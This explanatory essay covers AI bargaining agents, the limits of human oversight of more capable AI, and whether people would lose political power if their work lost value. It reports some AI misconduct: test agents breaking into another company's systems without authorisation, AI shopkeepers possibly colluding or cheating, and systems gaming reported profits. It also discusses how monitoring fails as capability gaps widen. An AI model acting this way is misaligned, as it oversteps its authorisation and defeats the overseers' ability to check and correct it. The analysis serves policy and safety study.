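The case for bargaining through an AI agent is strongest where one side has much more practice than the other. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who sell houses every week, and an agent could give her the experience of many such sales. An agent also has no competing demands on its time, so it can start looking for a summer rental 18 months ahead, negotiate with dozens of landlords at once and keep going for weeks. In Rubinstein's model, this persistence would help her only as far as she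 can afford to wait, because she still has to pay rent while the talks continue.

If deals were easier to make, more work would also be worth arranging. In the care example, a person's five visits an hour saved the AI six minutes, and arranging them could easily take that long. If her own agent found the clients, agreed the times and reported back using little compute, more of the gain would remain.

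In the wage example with the $25 machine, an agent as good as the employer's could raise the worker's share from a fifth back to a half, and her wage from $13 to $17.50. Over a year of 1,800 hours, she would earn $8,100 more, so she could afford to pay a lot for representation. The employer has as much at stake in each negotiation, but if it negotiates with 1,000 workers, it can reuse the same research and strategy for all of them. A union that bought one excellent agent for all its members would remove this disadvantage for workers.

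Whether a person could get an agent as strong as the other side's depends on how performance grows with compute. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if agents do better the more compute they use, their price may rise with the stakes, as lawyers' fees do. They expect the returns to diminish eventually, in which case a cheap agent would do nearly as well as an expensive one. In Project Deal, the difference between using a company's best model and its smallest was still worth an eighth of the sale price.

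The agent must also act in its user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent may have better data and need no setting up, but it can steer people towards deals that suit the platform. A job seeker who used a recruitment site's agent might be relying on a negotiator funded by employers' fees. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds that users usually cannot see whether an agent found the best offer or promoted a sponsored one.

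Using an outside agent would not solve the problem if the same company supplied both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. Companies that sold agents would have a commercial reason to be honest, since a reputation for betraying customers would ruin them, but only if customers could discover the betrayal.

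The employees in Project Deal could not tell when they had a weaker agent, even though it was on their side. Detecting a disloyal one would probably be harder. A worker could run the same negotiation through agents from several companies and compare the offers. This would cost little and expose an agent that did much worse than the others, but it would not reveal a better offer that all of them had missed or had reason to hide.

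If both sides use agents, the agents could also hinder one another. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if AI makes applying for a job almost effortless, employers may be flooded with applications and find it harder to identify good candidates. An employer's agent might also learn much about the lowest wage each applicant would accept. The applicant's agent would then need to know what to withhold, which the careless buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not.

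Shahidi and colleagues explicitly leave superintelligence out of their analysis, so their optimism applies to agents that people can roughly understand. Even a perfectly loyal agent as capable as the other party would not change the price of the machine. If the machine cost $8 an hour, the agent's best advice to the worker would be to take the other job at $10 while it was still available.

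## Could people oversee an economy they cannot follow?

A worker who sends an AI agent to negotiate for her still has to find out whether it served her well. A government that let AI run ports, banks and hospitals would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

People who oversee AI can fail because they cannot judge the work, cannot review all of it, or cannot act in time. A building inspector can fail in the same ways. He might be unable to tell a sound weld from a bad one, have 500 buildings to inspect in a week, or arrive after the builders have closed up the wall, when knowing about a bad weld no longer helps much. These failures need different remedies. Slowing the builders down would help an inspector who is overworked or late, but not one who can't recognise a bad weld.

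### Judging work that is better than one's own

Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. In one such method, debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Debate could help if noticing a flaw in an argument is easier than finding the answer alone. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But those judges lacked information, which is a smaller obstacle than being unable to follow the reasoning.

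Another method is to have a weaker model train a stronger one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years before GPT-4 and made many mistakes. With their best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the weaker model but worse than when it learned from correct answers. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task in their study closest to judging open-ended work.

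Neither experiment showed what happens as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversaw the other. The overseer had to judge a debate, identify the culprit in the party game Mafia, find a deliberate flaw in a computer program, or monitor an AI in a simulated company. The researchers compared each model's results with its score in a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. A 400-point lead means people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

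| Game | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold. Suppose an overseer beats a system of its own general level 91% of the time, and extra general ability helps both sides equally. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then gives these chances of success:

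| Gap in general rating | One overseer | Best chain | Links in the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 points | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,200 points | 1% | 19% | 6 |

The chain of overseers helps most when the gap is wide, but the chance of success still falls as the gap grows. If an overseer has no advantage against a system of its own level, a single overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds about 9% of the time, and adding links to the chain does not help.

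The percentages are a poor guide to how often a factory manager would succeed, because the overseers in these experiments were AI models, the games were much simpler than real work, and the figures come from lines fitted to the results. The differences between the games are probably more informative. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In the programming game, extra ability helped the overseer less than it helped the other side. How well people could judge a superior AI may therefore depend a lot on how they set up the contest.

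Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done, as correspondence chess seems to. An overseer who reaches that limit no longer needs to worry about the intelligence gap on that task.

How often people rely on oversight matters as well. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time until there is an even chance that oversight has failed at least once, assuming that a single failure is permanent. If weekly tests of oversight each had a 1% chance of failing, the half-life would be 69 weeks.

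### Reviewing more work than people can read

Software companies already have more AI output than their staff can read closely. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per person reached the target in the tenth month. AI use probably accounts for only part of the increase, since the paper's main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is a gain of about 50%.

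The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Colleagues looked at roughly 89 of the original 100 and 211 of the 310, so the number nobody looked at rose from about 11 to 99. Much of the extra reviewing was also thin, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without commenting.

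The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that later engineers will find hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its staff could spend on it, so the researchers treat the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry. Their data do not show whether other companies would protect code review better.

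Open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, show a similar pattern with more exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a share that had not changed since early 2024. The review rate was lower for pull requests with signs of AI, with a median shortfall of 8.1 percentage points. The shortfall disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents could write code on their own, so some of these people seem to have worked with little review already.

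*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI close without explicit review. Such pull requests from people who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect a careful project to spend more time checking non-owners' changes.

An overseer can check a random sample of an AI's decisions instead of reading them all. If 1% of the decisions are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether the AI made ten thousand decisions that month or ten million. Random checks could therefore keep up with enormous growth in output when faults are fairly common and each does limited harm. If only one decision in 100,000 is faulty, the sample must include about 300,000 decisions for the same chance of finding one. Checking that many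 would be too slow to catch a rare mistake that poisons a city's water. Sampling also fails if the inspector does not recognise the faults in the sample.

Quick checking helps only up to a point when someone must check every item. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a hundred reviewers can check what a thousand people produce. They could check a tenth of the work if AI produced as much as ten thousand people, and a hundredth if it produced as much as a hundred thousand.

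### What checking costs

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the limit on growth in an economy full of AI agents is people's capacity to check what the agents do. Their model has one cost for automating a task and another for verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as compute and knowledge accumulate. If nothing else changes, eight times as much compute cuts an $80 task to $10. The cost of verifying is

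w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before anyone can see whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. More compute does not change any of the three directly.

Hiring an expert may not make checking cheaper. Suppose someone who earns $100 an hour needs two hours to check a piece of work, so the check costs $200. Someone with twice the experience needs only one hour, but if she earns $250 an hour, the check costs $250. When results take years to appear, as with an investment in a new company, checking takes so long that few firms would pay to do it properly.

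Catalini and colleagues sort work by these two costs:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it cheaply | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| AI cannot do it cheaply | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

As AI gets cheaper, work moves up from the bottom row. Whatever people cannot afford to check ends up in the runaway risk zone.

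A firm might use AI there even if it knew the risk. Suppose an AI task earns a firm $50, but one task in a hundred goes wrong and does $10,000 of damage, an average of $100 per task. Checking costs $40 per task and catches every mistake. If the firm has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, it keeps $30 per task on average without checking and $10 with checking, so it does not check. Society loses $50 on average for every unchecked task. If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would bear that loss itself, so it would check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms bear these costs.

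Firms may be tempted to let another AI do the checking, as the software company did. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the two systems share blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same mistakes, 10% still get through, each now with two approvals. AI reviewers from different companies might do better, but their mistakes may still be related.

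The number of people who can check the work could also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing the junior version of it, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training future reviewers. Experts who write down how they make decisions may also be producing the data that trains their replacements. Both effects build up slowly, so a company could benefit from automation for years before it ran short of people able to check the work.

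This is a theory, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Catalini and colleagues count any checking a machine can do reliably as ordinary automated work, so only human verification remains. How much will remain is an empirical question. The software company's experience supports their claim about a shortage of reviewers, but it does not show that AI reviewers gave false confidence, since the company's rough measures of quality held steady.

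### Acting in time

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, before most of the people involved could work out what was happening. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary, which gives the following sequence.

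| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The futures price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
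| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the futures for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| After 2:45 | Prices of many individual shares keep falling. Some trade at a penny and others at $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the other computers began trading rapidly with each other, volume rose, and the program sold faster. A person watching the price would probably have slowed down. The same fund had earlier sold a similar amount using a mixture of human traders and programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

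People did step in, but this did not always help. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong, how much their firm could lose, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others sensibly withdrew, which left some shares with no buyers, so they traded at a penny. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Overseers who act too late can still do some good if they can reverse what happened.

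CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, published *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) four days after the fall. The paper disputes that trading algorithms were the cause and suggests that conflicting rules at different stock exchanges were to blame. CME had an interest in defending its market, and the regulators' staff had months longer to study the data. Both CME and the regulators' staff credit the five-second pause with helping to stop the fall in futures.

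The market-wide halts then in force were not triggered, because they required the Dow Jones share index to fall at least 10% and it fell only about 9%. Regulators then added safeguards that act sooner. From June 2010, trading in a share paused if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2011). In May 2012, the SEC approved a replacement rule that prevents trades outside a moving price band. It also lowered the market-wide thresholds from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that a fall of 7% or 13% now stops all trading for 15 minutes unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. A repeat of the 2010 fall would probably trigger the 15-minute halt. Market-wide halts stopped trading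 on four days in March 2020, according to the broker TD Ameritrade (2020).

Nobody has to understand a market to stop it this way. People decide in advance which number matters and how far it may move, and a machine acts on the decision within a second. This would still work against much more capable trading systems, as long as they could not get around the halt or trade somewhere else. But a halt needs a number that shows trouble early, as share prices do every second. If AI purchasing systems gradually made a country dependent on a single supplier, there might never be a sudden movement to trigger a halt. Some services, such as hospitals and electricity grids, also cannot simply stop for 15 minutes.

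A trading halt also gives AI systems time to plan. If an AI worked a hundred times as fast as a person, a 15-minute halt would give it the equivalent of 25 hours of a person's time. People would still benefit, because they could catch up while prices could not move, but the AI would have the same speed advantage when trading resumed.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also said a trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. A price limit would slow the resulting fall but would not show regulators why it had started.

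Outside finance, people may take much longer to notice a problem than to respond to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the two numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 times 97 is the answer. If most valuable work were this much easier to check than to do, people could oversee an AI far more capable than they were.

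Mathematical proofs come closest to work that people can oversee without following it. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language one step at a time. Its checking component can be small enough for specialists to examine closely, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. When a thousand agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into this form, a mathematician didn't need to trust any of them. If a superintelligence wrote a proof that no person could follow, the checker could still accept or reject it. The size of the intelligence gap does not affect this kind of checking, but it does affect human judgment and chains of overseers.

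A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given statement. A company could get a proof that its payment software never sends the same payment twice, even if the software sends every payment to the wrong account. Somebody has to notice that the statement leaves out something important, and the statements also become harder to read as AI builds more complicated systems.

Most economic decisions cannot be proved right. Nobody can prove that a merger is wise or that a school is well run. People learn whether such decisions were good years later, if ever, and by then the AI may have made thousands more like them. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products did jobs whose results people could check in seconds, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code. The success of those products is little evidence of how well people could oversee longer work.

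### Steering without understanding

People already control many things they do not fully understand. A shareholder in an airline could not design a jet engine, but she can read the accounts, vote against the directors or sell her shares. A central bank cannot follow every price in a country, but it manages reasonably well in most years by raising interest rates when inflation is too high and lowering them when inflation is too low.

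These arrangements depend on conditions that might not hold with a superintelligent AI. The shareholder relies on auditors who understand accounts as well as the company's managers do, and on competitors, journalists and disgruntled employees who might expose a lie. If the same AI ran the company, wrote the accounts and advised the auditors, she would lose most of these checks. Central bankers have time to correct their mistakes because borrowers and shops take months to react. Both the shareholder and the central bankers need numbers that are hard to fake and that continue to reflect what people want.

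The last condition can fail without any dishonesty. Suppose a manager saves $2 million a year by skipping repairs that will cost $20 million in five years. For four years, the profits look better than they should. An owner who knows something about the machinery might ask why the repair budget has fallen, but one who looks only at profits would probably reward the manager. A much more capable AI would find many more ways to raise reported profits, some of them as harmful as skipping repairs, even if it were not trying to deceive anyone.

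Anthropic's trials of AI shopkeepers show the strengths and limits of overseeing AI by its results. In Project Vend, which the company described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who asked for them, and lost money. The owners could see the loss in the shop's balance without understanding how the model worked. In a later phase, newer models mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk them into bad deals. Anthropic added an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper, but found that it helped more to require the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making promises. These shops were tiny, and their customers were mostly friendly colleagues. If a thousand AI-run shops competed for the same customers and suppliers, each owner could still see her shop's balance,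 but she could not tell from it whether the shop was cheating suppliers or colluding with rivals.

### Human work as the control of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the need for oversight to create work for people. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as industrial machinery turned many manual labourers into machine operators. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as treating AI like electricity, and quotes their objection to treating it as "akin to a separate species". In his World Bank conference slides on AI as normal technology, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. His short answer on labour is that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

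Their argument depends on there being many ways to control AI besides having one person watch one machine. Companies can limit what a system has access to, keep logs, run audits, build in automatic stops and divide authority between systems. Most of these take less attention than reading all the output, and the market halts are one example that works. If AI also spreads slowly because organisations take years to change, people have time to learn where each control fails.

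The software company's experience gives their prediction some support. When AI wrote more of the code, human attention became the scarce resource. But the company turned mostly to automated review, which suggests that firms will automate the checking too if they can. The cost of an AI checker would then cap a human checker's pay, as the cost of AI caps the accountant's, unless the law or customers require a person.

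*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Gradual effects so far do not prove that later ones will be gradual. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to once machines did that work better too.

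Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this assumes the kind of superintelligence they doubt. They think people with good tools can stay close to the best AI at much of what matters, and that limits on access and power count for more than differences in intelligence. If the gap stays modest, their account of future work seems plausible. If AI becomes as far ahead of people in judgment as a proof-writing system could already be in mathematics, people could still restrict what it can access and spend. They would have more trouble deciding when to loosen those restrictions, because they would need to know whether the AI has good reasons for asking.

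Those restrictions would also cost money. Suppose one company lets its AI buy supplies without approval and can restock in a minute, while its rival waits two days for a manager to sign. The rival is safer, but its customers may notice only the delay. Competition could therefore push companies to drop controls that they would all prefer to keep if their rivals kept them too. Market halts avoid this problem because they apply to everyone at once.

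### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring and managing workers, judging who may borrow money, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

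These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under an amending law that took effect in July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act requires overseers to understand the system, so that they can judge its decisions, and requires a way to stop it, so that they can act in time. But it doesn't say how many decisions one person may oversee in a day, so an employer could have a trained and authorised member of staff approve 2,000 job rejections in a morning. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

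The list of high-risk uses also leaves out some activities that matter to an economy, such as share trading, which falls under separate financial rules. The Act considers each system on its own and does not ask anyone to oversee what happens when thousands of approved systems buy from, sell to and respond to one another. In 2010, the selling program did roughly what its user had told it to do, and prices collapsed because of how the other programs reacted.

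A widening gap would put the most strain on the duty to understand. If no one could grasp the limits of a superintelligent hiring system, an employer could not honestly comply while using it. The employer could use a simpler system that someone understood, and give up whatever the better one offered. Or the standard could weaken until overseers only had to know how to operate the system.

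## If human work lost its value, would people lose political power?

European law requires employers to keep people in charge of hiring software, but only for as long as European governments want it to. Governments look after people partly because they need workers who pay tax, soldiers and police officers who carry out orders, and a public that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. If machines could supply all of this, governments would lose that reason to look after people.

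Suppose it costs the government $150,000 to school a child, and she pays $300,000 more in tax over her career because of it. Her schooling pays for itself, so the government has a financial reason to fund it even if officials don't care about children. If AI lowers her wages so far that the extra tax is only $20,000, the government loses $130,000 on her schooling. Parents could still demand schools, but they could no longer argue that schools make the government richer.

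Being useful has never been enough to give people power. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had no vote and no pay. Useful people gain influence when they can refuse to work, move elsewhere or turn their weapons on a ruler. The worry about AI is that people could do any of these things without affecting anyone powerful.

### How institutions might drift

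*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely without anyone intending it. People do steer them deliberately by voting or boycotting companies, but a café also opens at seven because its customers have money to spend and its staff want wages. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and households pay for it mainly by working. If AI did the work, most people would have no wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to find out what people wanted.

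Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in politics and culture. A government that needs thousands of officials has to act roughly within limits they will tolerate, because they can refuse orders. Harmful ideas have also needed living people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers usually shrank. AI officials might never refuse an order, and AI systems could keep spreading a creed even if it ruined its human followers.

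People could lose political power without anyone planning it. A company that saves money by replacing staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would slow the replacement, and weaker rules then save it more money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say in decisions, and a severe one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

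According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this kind assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a war that destroyed chip factories or a revolt by voters could stop that progress halfway. People would then still do much of the work, and governments would still need them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. Technology companies, for example, gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because a rival would otherwise have hired them. Companies don't need to offer AI such perks, and a state that lives on taxes from a handful of AI companies has little to gain from a well-educated population. The name comes from the "resource curse",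 the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do badly by their people.

They also give an older example of how technology can affect who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry then replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell.

Drago and Laine doubt that companies would keep people solvent just to have customers, because companies can also sell to each other, to governments and to the few people who still have money. A mining company could sell ore to a robot maker, which could sell robots to mines and rocket builders. A single shop would also lose by giving money to the unemployed, because they could spend most of it at other shops. If it handed out $100, it might get back only $5 in sales.

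Drago and Laine expect a few people, such as the owners of AI companies and the officials who tax them, to hold power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose it too. A minister could gain power by using AI police to ignore the voters, then lose it by signing AI-drafted laws that she cannot understand, even if she keeps her office. Giving everyone access to AI would help if the danger is a small group controlling all of it, but it would help much less if everyone then left their decisions to AI.

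### Would existing wealth decide who has influence?

If wages disappeared, people would have only what they already owned and what others gave them. Suppose two families each earn $60,000 a year from work, and one has $1 million invested while the other has $10,000, both at 5%. Their total incomes are $110,000 and $60,500, so the richer family's income is less than twice the other's. Without wages, their incomes would be $50,000 and $500, a ratio of a hundred to one.

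Laine made this argument before the essay series, in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He says that money is a poor substitute for talent today. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to powered flight. Talented people are rare and hard for rich investors to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay. AI scientists would largely remove these difficulties, because anyone with enough compute could run a copy of the best one. Money would then buy results more reliably, and talented people without money would have far fewer ways to rise.

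He mainly fears that the people on top when AI arrived would stay there permanently. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in it have come only from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He worries less about poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before everyone on Earth could receive $500,000, which would take four years if it doubled every three months.

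In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander says governments would quite likely step in. Voters who oppose a wealth tax now, because the economy needs investors, might feel differently about rich people who lived forever and did no work. The tax would only have to make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 20% a year and a fortune by 15% after tax, the fortune would shrink by almost nine tenths relative to the economy in 50 years.

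Kulveit and colleagues cite another objection, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's rich might likewise lose influence to whoever builds the new industries. That possibility makes the frozen society Laine fears less likely, but it also makes modest savings less likely to secure anyone's place in society.

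### The evidence from oil states

States funded by oil come closest to a test of this question, because they can operate without taxing most of their people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. He tested three explanations: that oil money lets governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, that it pays for stronger security forces, and that oil-based growth does not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. He found at least limited support for each.

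A correlation like this can mislead, because dictatorship can cause dependence on oil. Suppose a country produces $20 billion worth of oil and $80 billion worth of everything else, so oil is 20% of its economy. If a dictator wrecks the other industries until they produce only $30 billion, oil's share rises to 40%, although the country pumps no more than before.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, so that lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, could not explain the results. They found no evidence that oil and minerals made countries less democratic.

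Andersen and Ross replied that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. They argue that oil money helped dictators stay in power only after governments took control of the industry.

Other researchers at least partly agree with Haber and Menaldo. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democratic after long dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours.

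Ross later made a narrower claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Oil money could do that without turning a democracy into a dictatorship.

Dictators with similar resource income can also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers had to do to stay in power. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion, which gave him a reason to buy support with hospitals and schools.

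Norway shared its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil, and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine accept Norway as proof that good government can beat the curse. They add that few countries are as well governed and that such institutions take a long time to build.

AI could weaken people's political power more than oil has. An oil state still needs soldiers, police and civil servants, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries that employ people. Rulers might also stop fearing revolt if they had cheap armed drones and software that detected every conspiracy.

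In other ways, the comparison with oil is too gloomy. Much of the world's oil money went to governments that were already undemocratic, whereas many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a much older democracy than Norway. An oil state also has to buy most of what its people need, but an economy that ran on AI would produce those things itself, in much greater quantities. Paying everyone $30,000 a year takes 30% of national income if the average income is $100,000, but would take 3% if it were $1 million. Even a fairly selfish elite might agree to that to avoid trouble.

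The evidence from oil is therefore most worrying for people who don't already live in a democracy. According to Laine, only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

### Support for people who do not work

People do not need a job to have a claim on others' support. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and children, most of whom do not earn wages. The US government spends more than a fifth of its budget on Social Security, most of which goes to pensions.

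Support for pensioners and schoolchildren depends partly on other people's work. Workers accept the cost of pensions because they expect to be old one day, and they accept the cost of schools partly because the pupils will work in turn. If work disappeared and people still ran the government, those motives would weaken, but pensioners would still have votes and most people would still love their parents and children. If AI systems ran the government, the example of pensioners would prove very little, because an AI has no parents and will never need a pension. People's treatment would then depend on what the designers had made the AI care about.

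People can vote and own property without earning wages. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and shares pay dividends to owners who have never worked. Laine considers democracy the best advantage people have.

Somebody has to enforce an election result or a property deed. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler who ignores an election today needs thousands of people to go along with it, but with AI police and soldiers he would need only the few people who instructed them.

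This is why Alexander wants the US government to check whether AI companies tell their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could easily settle the matter now and might have enormous consequences later. Models that put elected governments first would still leave people's votes with some force. If AI systems obeyed nobody, the rights of voters and owners would depend on the AI choosing to respect them.

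In a comment on his own article about wages, Trammell gives a reason to expect income to be shared more widely under full automation. A high tax on a surgeon's income might lead her to give up her Saturday operations, while a robot surgeon would work on Saturday whatever tax its owner paid. Full automation would therefore remove one of the reasons for tolerating inequality. He guesses that most people would eventually live on investments or redistribution even if wages stayed high, and that income inequality might shrink.

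A tax on owners could still discourage them from building the robots. If investors respond to returns as strongly as the Anthropic Institute's scenarios assume, a tax that cut the return by a tenth would reduce the supply of capital by about 27%. Investors could also move to a country with lower taxes. Drago and Laine fear that a state that funded a basic income by taxing AI would fall behind its rivals for this reason.

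Trammell's point would hold even if machines were far more capable than people, as long as people own the machines and the machines obey the law. A robot a million times better than a human at surgery would work just as well however much tax its owner paid. But if AI systems controlled their own income and could refuse to hand it over, taxing it would require their consent.

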